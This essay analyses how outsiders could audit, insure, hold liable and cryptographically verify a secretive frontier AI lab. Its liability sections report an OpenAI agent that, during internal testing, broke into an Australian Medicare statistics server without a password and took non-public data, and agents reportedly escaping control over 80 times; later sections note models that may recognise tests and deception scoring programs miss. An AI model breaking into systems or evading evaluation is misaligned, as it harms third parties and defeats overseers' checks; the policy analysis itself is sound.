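Very few organisations are qualified to audit a frontier lab. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that the field had only a few hundred full-time specialists, including 21 to 50 staff at METR, 15 to 20 at Apollo Research and more than 100 technical staff at the UK's AISI. Apollo has since agreed to put six people inside OpenAI for four months, so it might have few to spare if a lottery assigned it to SSI. SSI could also reasonably object to an auditor who had just left a competitor's office and might be going back. It would have less reason to object to government auditors, provided they didn't leave for a rival.

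The small number of labs makes random re-checks less effective. If a supervisor re-checks one audit in five, an auditor with 15 clients has about a 4% chance of escaping a re-check in any year, while an auditor with two clients has a 64% chance. The auditor with two clients would also lose half of them by failing one. However, a supervisor with only ten labs to oversee could re-check all of them every year. At $500,000 each, roughly the price of the most basic audit, this would cost $5 million.

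A more basic problem is that SSI loses nothing without a certificate. In Lizzeri's example, sellers pay the certifier because buyers would pay nothing for uncertified goods. SSI has no buyers, and it has raised billions of dollars from investors without any public certificate, so someone else would have to make one necessary.

Governments often use their buying power to require audits, and Brundage and colleagues suggest they do this for the AI they buy. That wouldn't affect SSI, which has nothing to sell them. Nvidia could refuse to deliver hardware to an uncertified lab, but it would lose a sale, and SSI could go back to using Google's chips. Suppliers would have to act together, which they are unlikely to do unless a government makes them.

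SSI's investors are better placed to choose the auditor, because they can withhold money until the auditor reports. But once they own shares, they benefit from a favorable audit almost as much as the founders do, since it would help SSI raise its next round at a higher price. Investors who want an honest audit should let someone else pick the auditor and have the full report sent to a regulator as well.

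Only legislators could require every such lab to get a certificate, whatever its investors and suppliers wanted. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would have required the largest developers to hire licensed IVOs but let them choose which ones. A stronger law would apply to any lab planning a training run above a certain size, even one without revenue. A public body would assign the auditor or send its own staff, and the lab would pay through a levy on its computing costs. A 0.5% levy on a $400 million training run would raise $2 million, which should pay for a moderately deep audit. The public body would also need the power to stop the run if the lab failed the audit. Gujarat's dirtiest factories had good reason to fear their regulator because it could turn off their electricity.

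## Do liability and insurance work when nothing has been sold?

A lab that no auditor has examined may still have to pay damages if its model harms someone. In the credence-goods experiment, a very strict form of liability did more than any other condition to make sellers supply good work. But the people who sue careless companies are often their customers, who can claim for breach of contract or for a defective product. SSI has sold nothing, so anyone its models harmed would probably have no prior relationship with it.

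### Which claims a stranger could bring

A stranger harmed by a lab would ordinarily sue for negligence. They would have to show that the lab owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused the harm. This is hard to show against a secretive lab, because the victim doesn't know what precautions it took and there is no settled standard of reasonable care for an experimental AI agent. US courts also often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses, which could rule out claims by many victims of a computer break-in.

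Under strict liability, the victim doesn't have to prove carelessness. US courts apply it to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting, and to keeping wild animals. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) quotes a software company's security chief who compared AI developers, with some hesitation, to a tiger owner who leaves the cage unlocked. Under strict liability, the tiger's owner is normally liable even if the cage was locked. Courts would have to decide whether this kind of strict liability, which traditionally covers physical harm, extends to AI agents.

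The EU has extended strict product liability to AI. Its revised directive can cover a product that a company puts into service without selling it, so it might reach a lab that used its own model there. But it compensates only individuals, not companies or governments. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) notes that the EU withdrew a separate proposal that would have presumed fault in a broader range of cases. The paper also models whether the developer or the user of an AI system should pay for its mistakes. Making developers liable encourages them to improve accuracy that users can't observe, while making users liable can encourage them to check the system's output. A lab that uses only its own model is both developer and user, so it would have both incentives.

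### The Medicare breach

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that provides statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards on its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent first failed to get non-public data from another agency. It then found a way to run instructions on the Medicare server without a password, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

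OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of past runs. It told Services Australia, the agency responsible for the site, on 10 September, by emailing an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Staff noticed the email a day and a half later, and the news took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office.

In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and said the breach happened "during internal training and evaluation". The government's inquiry, PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, found the timing and method of the first disclosure "inadequate". No customer was involved, so a lab that releases no products could do the same harm if its agents could reach the internet.

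The Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, said in September that there would "obviously be legal consequences". A lawyer quoted in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) explains that prosecution would be difficult because offences such as unauthorised access to restricted data require intention or knowledge. An AI agent isn't a legal person and can't have either, so a prosecutor would have to attribute intention or knowledge to a company that may not have ordered or foreseen what the agent did. Prosecutors would face the same difficulty under the main US computer-crime law. One former prosecutor told Tucker that the Justice Department could still act against a company that tested its agents recklessly.

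By November, Australia had announced no charges, and Albanese did not answer directly when a reporter asked whether this was because OpenAI had not technically broken the law. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes the government's plans for a regulator that could penalise AI companies for refusing independent checks or failing to report incidents quickly. The government also accepted a recommendation to consider a "failure to prevent" offence. Prosecutors could then convict a company whose model engaged in harmful conduct if the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm, without having to prove that the company intended it. But the government expects to legislate in 2027, and new criminal offences rarely apply to earlier conduct.

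### What the California lawsuit has revealed

California has gone further than Australia. On 16 November its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). He relied on the state's general law against unfair and unlawful business practices, which might also apply to a lab too small for SB 53's fines. A nonprofit has also sued over the break-in (Law360, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). OpenAI complains that Bonta's suit "appears to single out OpenAI" (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*).

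The penalty may be small. The business-practices law allows up to $2,500 per violation, so if a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, OpenAI would owe at most $200,000. Courts can count violations in other ways, and an order to change how OpenAI tests its agents could matter more than the money.

The case has already produced information, though. According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had published 19 cases by mid-October. The two counts may rest on different definitions of an incident, but the larger one came out only because a public official was investigating. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If the case reaches discovery, when both sides must hand over evidence, OpenAI will have much less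 choice about what it reveals.

SSI would face such demands only if someone suspected the company. Services Australia learned about the Medicare breach because OpenAI looked for it and emailed the agency.

### Why a lab may ignore most of the harm

Even if a victim wins in court, the lab may be unable to pay. Economists call a company judgement-proof if it has too few assets to pay for the harm it might cause. Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that such a company takes too little care, because it can't lose more than its assets however much harm it causes.

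Suppose a lab has $7 billion, and its model has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm. The lab could cut that chance to 0.5% by spending $200 million a year on precautions. These numbers are invented, since nobody knows the real ones.

- For society, the care prevents an average of $500 million of harm a year (0.5% of $100 billion), so it is well worth buying.
- For the lab, it prevents an average loss of only $35 million a year (0.5% of $7 billion), so the lab does not buy it.

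The care would pay for itself only if the lab had at least $40 billion at stake. SSI falls short even if we count the value of its owners' shares as well as its cash. At its April 2025 valuation of $32 billion, the care would save the owners $160 million, which is less than it costs. A company worth a trillion dollars, as one critic described OpenAI, would buy the care. The judgement-proof problem is therefore worse at a small, rich lab than at its largest competitors, though a $10 trillion disaster would bankrupt any of them.

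Shavell also found that judgement-proof companies take on too many dangerous activities. Without the extra care, the project in the example causes an average of $1 billion of harm a year, but the lab expects to pay only $70 million of that. It would go ahead even if the project's benefits were worth just $100 million.

The lab also spends its money on chips and researchers. Once it has spent $5 billion, the same care is worth only $10 million to it, even though its model may be more dangerous than before.

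### Which remedies would change the lab's decision?

The table shows how the main proposals apply to this example. The lab pays for the care only if doing so saves it more than the $200 million cost.

| Remedy | What the care saves the lab each year | Does the lab buy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $35 million | No |
| Negligence, with a clear standard that the care would meet | $70 million | No |
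| Strict liability, plus $3.5 billion in punitive damages for each near miss | $210 million | Yes, barely |
| Compulsory insurance for $1 billion | $40 million | No |
| Compulsory insurance for $100 billion | $500 million | Yes, if the insurer can see the care |
| A $7 billion bond | $35 million | No |
| Investors liable for whatever the lab can't pay | $500 million | Yes, if the investors can pay |

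Strict liability makes it easier for victims to win, but they can't collect money the lab doesn't have. A clear negligence standard works better here because a lab that meets it owes nothing even if a disaster happens, so taking the required care removes the lab's whole 1% chance of losing $7 billion. But that incentive still isn't enough, and no such standard exists for superintelligence.

The SAFE AI Act, the discussion draft that would put government evaluators inside AI companies, would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's comparison of the bills. This would help in a case like the Medicare breach, where nobody at the company meant the agent to break in, but it would not make a $7 billion lab take a $100 billion risk seriously. Some in the industry may want less liability. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary,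 told lawmakers that AI labs were asking for a "liability exemption", which he opposed (Tucker).

**Punitive damages** are payments on top of compensation. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil, the critic of self-chosen certifiers, proposes using them for near misses, small accidents that could have been much worse. The lab would then pay for the risk of a disaster while it still had the money. The table assumes that near misses are ten times as common as disasters and that the care also halves their yearly chance, from 10% to 5%. If the lab pays $3.5 billion for each near miss, the care saves it an expected $175 million a year, in addition to the $35 million from the lower chance of disaster.

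Weil's proposal depends on smaller accidents happening before disasters. If a model behaves well until it can do enormous damage, there is no earlier accident to punish. The proposal would also require a big change in US law. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that they should rarely reach ten times the compensation. If cleaning up the Medicare breach cost $1 million, that would suggest a limit of around $9 million.

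Heavy damages could also discourage labs from looking for near misses. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching its own records, and a lab that stood to lose $3.5 billion might prefer not to search. The damages would have to be much lower for a lab that reported promptly and much higher for one that concealed an accident.

**A bond** is money that the lab deposits in advance and loses if it causes harm. It doesn't increase the $7 billion the lab already has, but it stops the lab from spending the money before it causes harm. A government could demand a bond of more than $40 billion, and labs that couldn't raise it would have to stay out of the field. Shavell noted in 2005 that such rules can also exclude companies whose work is worth its risks.

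Bonds may be more useful for enforcing audits than for covering disasters. Suppose a lab would forfeit a $1 billion bond if it were caught hiding a model from its auditor, and the chance of being caught is 20%. Hiding the model would cost the lab $200 million on average, even if the model never harmed anyone.

**Investor liability** would remove the usual rule that shareholders can lose only what they put in. Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman proposed in 1991 that shareholders should pay a company's unpaid damages in proportion to their holdings. In the example, a shareholder with 10% would owe $9.3 billion of the $93 billion shortfall. Investors would have a strong reason to demand safety tests that they can now ignore. Nvidia could afford such a bill, but most venture capital funds couldn't, and people with little to lose might end up owning the shares. Many investors would also refuse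 to fund AI labs, though some people would consider that a benefit.

Directors have far too little money to cover the cost of a disaster, but a penalty much smaller than that cost could still influence them. Shareholders sued Boeing's directors for failing to oversee safety before the two 737 MAX crashes, and the case settled in 2021 for $237.5 million, which insurers paid. Personal penalties would probably work better if directors couldn't insure against them.

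### When would an insurer check the lab?

Weil's plan to let insurers choose the auditors would work only if an insurer could price the risk, inspect the lab and refuse coverage.

Pricing is the hardest part of insuring these labs. Car insurers can use data from millions of accidents, but disasters at a lab would be too rare for that. A lab with a 1% yearly chance of disaster has about a 90% chance of going ten years without one, and a lab with half the risk has about a 95% chance, so their claims records would usually look identical. The insurer would have to judge the lab's precautions directly, so it would need the same access as a good auditor.

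Without inspection, compulsory insurance could weaken a lab's incentive to be careful. An insurer that can't tell whether the lab has spent the $200 million on care has to charge the same premium either way. If the policy covers everything, the lab saves nothing by being careful, so even the original $35 million incentive disappears. Shavell made this point about compulsory insurance in general.

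An insurer's incentive to insist on care also depends on the size of the policy. If the policy covers the full $100 billion, a fair premium would be $1 billion a year without the $200 million of care and $500 million with it. If it covers only $1 billion, the premium would be $10 million without the care and $5 million with it. An insurer that saves $5 million has no reason to insist on $200 million of care. It might pay for a moderately deep audit, and it would insist on cheap precautions such as cutting experimental agents off from the internet. That precaution might have been enough to prevent the Medicare breach. Toby Walsh, an AI scientist at the University of New South Wales, made much the same suggestion to Information Age.

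An insurer's power to refuse cover matters only if the lab needs the policy. As with audit certificates, the law would have to create that need, by barring SSI from training or running a powerful model without insurance. Outsiders would also need to know the result, but insurers normally keep their inspections confidential. A policy might also exclude exactly the risks that worry the public. Outsiders would learn more from a published certificate listing the insurer, the coverage limit and the exclusions than from SSI's mission statement.

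Insurers don't always inspect, even when they can. *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (Abraham and Schwarcz, 2022) argues that insurers often have cheaper ways to protect themselves, such as charging more, capping payments or excluding a risk.

### What insurers have done so far

Insurers have responded to AI partly by excluding it from coverage. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI-related claims. AIG said it had no plans at the time to use its exclusions. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the US industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

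Specialist insurers have moved in the opposite direction. Armilla began selling cover for AI errors through Lloyd's of London in 2025. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which launched that July, combines insurance with a safety standard and audits, and planned policies of up to $50 million. Supporters of using insurance for oversight want something close to this, but the products are mainly for businesses that sell or use AI agents. Those businesses have contracts and customers, and their losses are much easier to estimate than the harm from an unreleased superintelligence.

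The largest labs have struggled to buy enough insurance. In October 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources put the amount much lower. Even the higher figure is 0.3% of the harm in the example. OpenAI and Anthropic were also considering setting aside investors' money to pay claims, an arrangement that involves no outside inspection.

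### The nuclear comparison

Insurers also excluded nuclear accidents from ordinary policies when civil nuclear power began in the 1950s. They then formed pools in which many companies each took a small share of the risk. In the United States, the operator of a large nuclear plant must buy $500 million of cover. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. The law limits the industry's liability to that amount and leaves Congress to decide what to do about any further damage.

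The insurance pool's engineers inspect the nuclear plants, and their findings affect premiums. Because the owners share payments, each also has a financial reason to care about safety at the others' plants. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the industry set up its own body to inspect and rate plants.

A similar pool for AI would have far fewer members. If ten labs had to share a $100 billion loss equally, each would owe $10 billion, and the lab in the example has only $7 billion. Labs would also be reluctant to let competitors inspect them, so the pool would need its own inspectors. Nuclear insurers could study a reactor design, and engineers understood fairly well the main ways it could fail, but SSI hasn't said what it is building.

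Nuclear power also shows how far insurance can fall short. Japanese law made the operator of the Fukushima plant liable without limit, whether or not it was at fault, and required financial cover of 120 billion yen. The government's estimate of the cost of the 2011 disaster later passed 20 trillion yen, more than 160 times the required cover, and the operator survived only with government support.

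### Can liability work before the harm happens?

Courts act only after the harm, which is too late if the harm is irreversible. Supporters of insurance reply that premiums affect labs beforehand. A lab charged an extra $500 million a year for poor monitoring would bear that cost long before any accident, and an insurer that refused cover could stop a training run before it began.

The reply is right about harms that insurers can afford. Neither the lab nor the insurer could pay for larger harms. A policy with a $1 billion limit pays the same $1 billion whether a disaster costs $2 billion or kills everyone, so the premium gives the lab no extra reason to prevent the worse outcome. For such risks, a legislature would have to set the safety conditions itself and make insurers or inspectors enforce them, rather than rely on premiums.

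## Can a lab prove facts about its models without revealing them?

Insurers, auditors and regulators need information from inside a lab, but labs worry that whatever they share will leak. Cryptography can solve part of this problem by letting a lab prove certain narrow facts about a secret file or model to someone who never sees it. Each proof still requires the outsider to trust something.

### Committing to a document before revealing it

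The simplest tool is a cryptographic commitment, a short code that a lab publishes now so that anyone can check, when the lab later reveals the file, that it hasn't changed. The lab makes the code by running the file through a hash function. SHA-256, a common one, turns a file of any size into a 64-character string. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same string.

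Suppose SSI writes in a test report that its monitors caught 62% of planted rule violations. It finishes the report on 1 March 2027 and that day publishes the report's hash, a 64-character string computed from the text, somewhere it can't alter later, such as a newspaper. In 2029, a regulator asks what SSI knew at the time. SSI hands over the report, and the regulator runs the same hash function on it and gets the same string. She now knows that this exact report existed by 1 March 2027.

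She doesn't know whether the report is true, or whether it was the only one. SSI could have written 101 reports, one for each whole percentage from 0 to 100, and published a string for each. It could then reveal whichever 2027 report had the figure it later wanted. A lab could also mislead her without writing any false reports, by testing ten versions of its model, committing to an accurate report on each, and revealing only the one with the best results.

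To prevent this, the lab should number its commitments, state what each one covers, and promise to open all of them by a fixed date. Outsiders can then count any commitment still unopened after that date against the lab.

Short files need another precaution. If SSI committed to only the figure 62%, anyone could hash every whole percentage from 0 to 100 and see which one matched. The lab therefore adds a long random number to the file before hashing it.

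A lab can also commit to a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, by hashing them. An ordinary server can hash a terabyte of weights within an hour or so. An auditor who hashes the model she tests in March and the model the staff use in May can tell whether they are the same. Any further training changes the hash, so a lab that updates its model daily would need a new commitment every day.

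SSI could start by writing a document that defines what keeping safety "ahead" means and lists what would make the company stop, then publishing the document's hash. The hash would reveal no secrets, and SSI would find it much harder to reinterpret its promise later.

### Showing which program a chip ran

A commitment can't show what a lab's computers did. Attestation can, up to a point. It is a signed statement from hardware or software about which program or model was run. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes a system that uses an AMD processor and an Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI. It works roughly like this:

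1. The manufacturers burn a secret key into each chip.
2. The hardware hashes the software that the machine has loaded.
3. The chips sign a report with their keys, which shows that they are genuine and are running in a protected mode.
4. The outsider checks the signatures and compares the hash with the published hash of the program they expected.

If that program accepts only weights with a particular hash, the report also shows which model ran. Nvidia says its protected mode reaches up to 98% of normal speed, so model size is not much of an obstacle to attestation.

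Companies already use attestation to protect customers' data. Miller's *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (2026) lists several smaller providers that advertise it and notes that OpenAI said in November it was testing a similar service. Attestation could also help with safety tests. *Attestable Audits*, by Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, presents a prototype that runs safety benchmarks inside protected hardware, hiding the model from the auditor and the questions from the developer.

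The outsider still has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the program itself. A chip can sign an accurate report about software that leaks secrets. Miller describes a recent campaign in which a researcher planted fake secrets in prompts and watched for anyone who used them. OpenRouter, a service that passes prompts to many AI companies, then disconnected three providers, apparently including one that runs models only on protected hardware. This doesn't show that the hardware failed, because secrets can also leak from the software around it.

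Physical access is a bigger problem for a lab without releases. Nvidia's documentation for the H100 excludes "sophisticated physical attacks", as noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* points out. That exclusion is tolerable when a customer rents a machine from a large cloud company with little reason to attack its own hardware. But a lab that wants to deceive an auditor may have the machines in its own building. In October 2025, academic researchers described TEE.fail, an attack that used a device costing less than $1,000 to extract signing keys from up-to-date Intel servers. With such a key, a lab could forge a report about a program it never ran. An auditor should therefore run important tests on machines guarded by someone other than the lab.

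### Checking how a lab trained its model

Proof of training is meant to show that a given set of weights came from the recorded data and training steps. The lab keeps its training code, the data in the order it was used, and the weights saved during training, and commits to all of them. A checker then picks stretches of the run at random, repeats each one from its starting weights, and compares the results with the saved weights.

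Suppose a training run has 1,000 stretches and the lab has falsified 50 of them. A checker who repeats 60 stretches has about a 96% chance of catching at least one of the falsified ones. Repeating 6% of a $400 million run would cost about $24 million. If the lab falsified only one stretch, the same check would miss it 94% of the time, and a single stretch may be enough to teach a model something dangerous.

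The comparison is also inexact. AI chips round their arithmetic slightly differently depending on how they group the work, so repeating the same computation honestly can give different results. *DiFR* (2025), which concerns the easier task of checking a finished model's answers, cites a test in which one model received the same input 1,000 times and produced 80 different outputs, even with deliberate randomness switched off. A checker therefore has to allow for small differences, and a dishonest lab can try to hide changes within that allowance.

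This check also requires the lab to show the checker its data and weights. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a computation gave a certain result without revealing its inputs, could keep both secret. But Kaizen, a 2024 system, took about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for an image model with 10 million weights. Large language models have tens of thousands of times as many. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang write that rules based on training compute still depend on self-reporting because no technical method exists for verifying training.

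### Proving a model's answer in secret

Proofs about a finished model's answers have improved much faster. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) gives a simple example of how such proofs work. A program adds two secret numbers and publishes the total, 5. The proof shows that the program ran correctly without revealing whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4. To make the proof, software turns every step of the program into equations and commits to the values in them. It must then answer randomly chosen checks on those values, and a false step would almost certainly make at least one check fail.

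In a proof about an AI model, the secret numbers are the weights. The lab commits to them once, then proves that the committed model gave a particular reply to a particular prompt.

In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues) still described these proofs as infeasible for large models. By November, Anthropic and its academic partners had built FlashProve, a free prototype that handles a model with 400 billion parameters. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify limits on the pace of AI development.

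Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that FlashProve takes about 39 minutes to commit to the model. It then proves about 110 tokens (words or parts of words) a second on one H100. Proving a reply takes 72 to 94 times as much chip time as producing it.

Even at that ratio, proving the results of a safety test is affordable because the test involves few tokens. Proving an auditor's 3,000 test prompts, at 1,024 tokens each including the replies, would take one chip about eight hours and cost about $16 at $2 an hour. Proving everything the staff do with the model would cost at least $720 million a year if the lab spent $10 million a year on running it. Proving a random 1% sample would cost about $7 million, which a rich lab could afford.

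The more serious limit is that the prototype can't handle more than 1,024 tokens per request, about two pages of text, as Razzaq (2026) reports in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*. An agent that spends hours changing code produces far more than that, and agents are what people most need to check.

FlashProve hides a model's weights, but the checker has to know what kind of calculation the model performs. SSI may not want to publish even that much if its most valuable secret is a new design. A proof could hide the design as well, but it would take more computation.

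Shahar Papini, a former SSI engineer, is now working on this technology. He spent roughly a year at SSI before becoming chief technology officer of Attestable, according to CTech's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence engineer walks away to fix what AI breaks*. Globes' *SSI exec leaves to found AI startup in Tel Aviv* says he founded the company in July 2025 with several former executives of StarkWare, a cryptography company that also had people working on FlashProve. Nothing public suggests that SSI uses Attestable's product.

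Attestable announced in August 2026 that it had made practical zero-knowledge proofs possible. It reported proving an impressive 53 tokens a second on one H100 for Gemma 4 31B, a Google model with about 31 billion parameters, in sequences of up to 16,000 tokens. Outsiders can't yet check these figures. As noze points out, by 12 August the company hadn't named its proof system or released anything that would let others repeat the tests. FlashProve is the better evidence for now because its code is public.

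Another startup, Lucid Computing, uses hardware attestation to prove where a model ran. The company raised $13 million in November, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Lucid Computing's $13M Bet* (2026).

### How a valid proof can mislead

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a particular program gave a particular result, so it is only as reliable as that program. Google learned this in the spring of 2026. Its researchers had designed a method for a future quantum computer to break a common type of encryption in as little as nine minutes. To show that the design worked without giving it to attackers, they published a proof that a checking program had tested it on 9,024 random inputs and counted the resources it needed.

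Two weeks later, the security firm Trail of Bits published a proof of a false result that passed Google's own verification. The proof was for a design that supposedly needed none of the most resource-intensive operations, while Google's designs needed at least 2.1 million. Trail of Bits had no such design. It had used bugs in Google's checking program to hide the operations from the counter, and anyone who relied on the proof alone would have been misled. Google fixed the bugs, and Trail of Bits says they don't affect Google's scientific claims.

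FlashProve's developers tried to reduce this risk by verifying their protocol in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Pogorelec notes that they still don't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running software all match. If SSI proved that a scoring program had found no violations in its tests, outsiders would likewise need to read the scoring program and look for mistakes.

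### Finding the training run that nobody mentioned

Proofs about one model can't show that the lab has no others. An auditor can look for signs of others by comparing recorded jobs with the chips' capacity, but that still relies on the lab's own records. Accounting for computing power is meant to replace those records with evidence that is harder to fake, such as signed logs from the chips or reruns of randomly chosen parts of the recorded work.

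The accounts never balance perfectly, and the gap matters more at a larger lab. Suppose a lab has 10,000 chips that each do 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, or about 10^25 a month in total. If the checks account for 90% of that, the lab could use the other 10% for a hidden run, but it would need about eight years to reach the 10^26 operations at which California's law applies. A lab with 100,000 chips could do it in under ten months. Nvidia has promised SSI a tenfold increase in computing power, after which the same percentage gap could hide ten times as much computation.

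A lab could also rent chips through another company or keep them abroad, and cryptography can't reveal chips that nobody has declared. Finding them would take purchase records, inspections and estimates of computing power based on public evidence.

Some researchers would make verification easier by temporarily banning training and allowing chips only to run approved models. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) warns against relying on this approach alone, because checking that training stays within agreed limits would let some training continue. SSI exists to train new models, so such a ban would shut down most of its work. To keep training, it would need outsiders to be able to check those limits, which is the kind of verification furthest from ready.

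David (in Somerville), who says he isn't an expert, writes in his overview *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026) that none of these systems is ready for a treaty. He thinks a pause agreed today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Brundage and colleagues likewise judged in January that the two highest audit levels were not yet technically feasible.

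The table compares the tools.

| Tool | What it proves | What outsiders must trust | Cost and largest scale shown | In use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | A file existed by a certain date and hasn't changed | The hash function, and the lab's list of commitments | Almost free at any size | Yes, widely in computer security |
| Attestation | A genuine chip loaded a particular program | The manufacturer, the program, and whoever guards the machine | A few per cent of speed at best; suits large models | Yes, in commercial AI services |
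| Proof of training | Recorded data and steps lead to these weights | The checker, who sees the secrets, and the allowance for small differences | About 6% of the training cost in the example; zero-knowledge versions only for small models | No |
| Zero-knowledge proof of an answer | The committed model gave this reply to this prompt | The mathematics and the checking software | 72 to 94 times the cost of the reply; 400 billion parameters | Prototypes only |
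| Accounting for computing power | Recorded work explains most of what the known chips could do | That there are no other chips | No established cost | Not ready |

### Proving that a test happened doesn't make it a good test

These tools could make it very hard for a lab to lie about a test result. Suppose a lab commits to its model's weights on Monday. On Tuesday, an auditor sends the lab 3,000 prompts it has never seen. On Wednesday, the lab returns the replies, with proofs that the committed model produced them and that a published scoring program found no violations. The lab can't have edited the replies or trained the model on the prompts, and it can't claim to have run a test that never took place.

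The model may be dangerous even if every proof is valid. The proofs would hold even if the test was flawed, for example because the model recognised it, the scoring program missed subtle deception, or the prompts were nothing like the model's daily work.

To prove that a model is aligned, a lab would need a test that only aligned models can pass. Nobody has such a test, and none of the tools described here provides one. Making the proofs run faster or use less compute won't solve this problem.

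Verifying precautions is more promising. SSI could use attestation to show that its research agents run only inside a program that copies every action to a monitor and blocks access to the internet. It could publish that program without publishing anything about the model, and outsiders could then judge whether the program did what SSI said. They would still have to trust the people guarding the machines, and they would need evidence that no agents ran elsewhere.

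### Two discoveries about encryption

Anthropic has recently had to convince outsiders of two discoveries made with unreleased models, and it did so in very different ways.

In October 2026, Anthropic announced that an internal version of Claude had solved an old puzzle about elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects much of the internet's traffic. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied "seed" numbers for a standard adopted in 2000 without explaining where they came from, and some people suspected that it had chosen them to create a secret weakness. People looking for the source had relied on an NSA employee's recollection that the seeds came from a joke phrase, but Claude worked out in under half an hour that they came from an ordinary random number generator started from the clock.

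Filippo Valsorda, who had announced a bounty for the answer three years earlier, reproduced the result. Others can do the same by running the generator and comparing its output with the published seeds, without using Claude or trusting Anthropic. The check confirms the answer but not how long the model took, for which the public still has to rely on Anthropic's word.

The second discovery came with no such check. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithm and withheld their methods because details could help attackers.

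The public therefore has to rely on governments. Two days before the announcement, Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists, "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). This is good evidence because the NCSC has the expertise to judge such a claim and nothing to sell. But it learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels, so the British and American statements may not be independent confirmations.

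Whitehouse vouched for the discovery but not for the companies' precautions. Anthropic and OpenAI say they have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, but readers can't check these safety claims.

The companies could perhaps have published a zero-knowledge proof, as Google did, but outsiders would have needed to know what the proof was about, and naming the algorithm would have shown attackers where to look. An intermediary is sometimes the best option. SSI could use one too, by showing a government agency something it can't safely publish.

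Secrecy still had a downside. Rumours had circulated for two weeks, including false claims that someone had broken RSA, another widely used type of encryption. On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on a separate subject, the lattice cryptography behind some newer standards. Cryptographers could read these, and Martin (2026) reported in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that by the next day they were explaining that the attack in one of the papers posed no practical threat. Cryptographers can't offer the same reassurance about a finding they haven't seen.

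### What the weaknesses may mean for these tools

The tools in this section rely on cryptography, and the public doesn't know whether the weaknesses affect any of them. Anthropic and OpenAI say the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the post-quantum standards (designed to resist quantum computers) from NIST, the US standards agency. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) quotes US agencies that ruled out an "immediate and widespread threat". There is no reason to treat existing proofs or attestations as broken.

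Attestation would be harmed most if that changed. Current AMD, Intel and Nvidia chips sign their reports with elliptic-curve signatures. The joint statement doesn't say whether those are among the affected algorithms. If they are, anyone who turned the weakness into a practical attack could forge a report without touching the chip. Engineers can't replace a key burned into the hardware as easily as they can update software.

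Commitments and FlashProve rely on hash functions. According to Razzaq, Anthropic believes this makes FlashProve secure against quantum computers. One of the NIST standards also uses hash functions for its signatures, so the companies' assurance about those standards is mildly encouraging, though it doesn't directly cover FlashProve.

NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) warns that cryptography is developing "more quickly than we are used to". A lab that wants its evidence to last should therefore commit to each file with two different hash functions, and commit again with a newer function if either starts to look weak. It has to do this before the old functions fail, because afterwards it could write a new report that matches the old hashes, and the regulator in 2029 could not tell.

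## What can outsiders learn without the lab's cooperation?

Proofs and audits need the lab's agreement. If SSI refuses them, outsiders can still learn something from people who have worked there and from the chips and electricity it uses.

### What an employee can see

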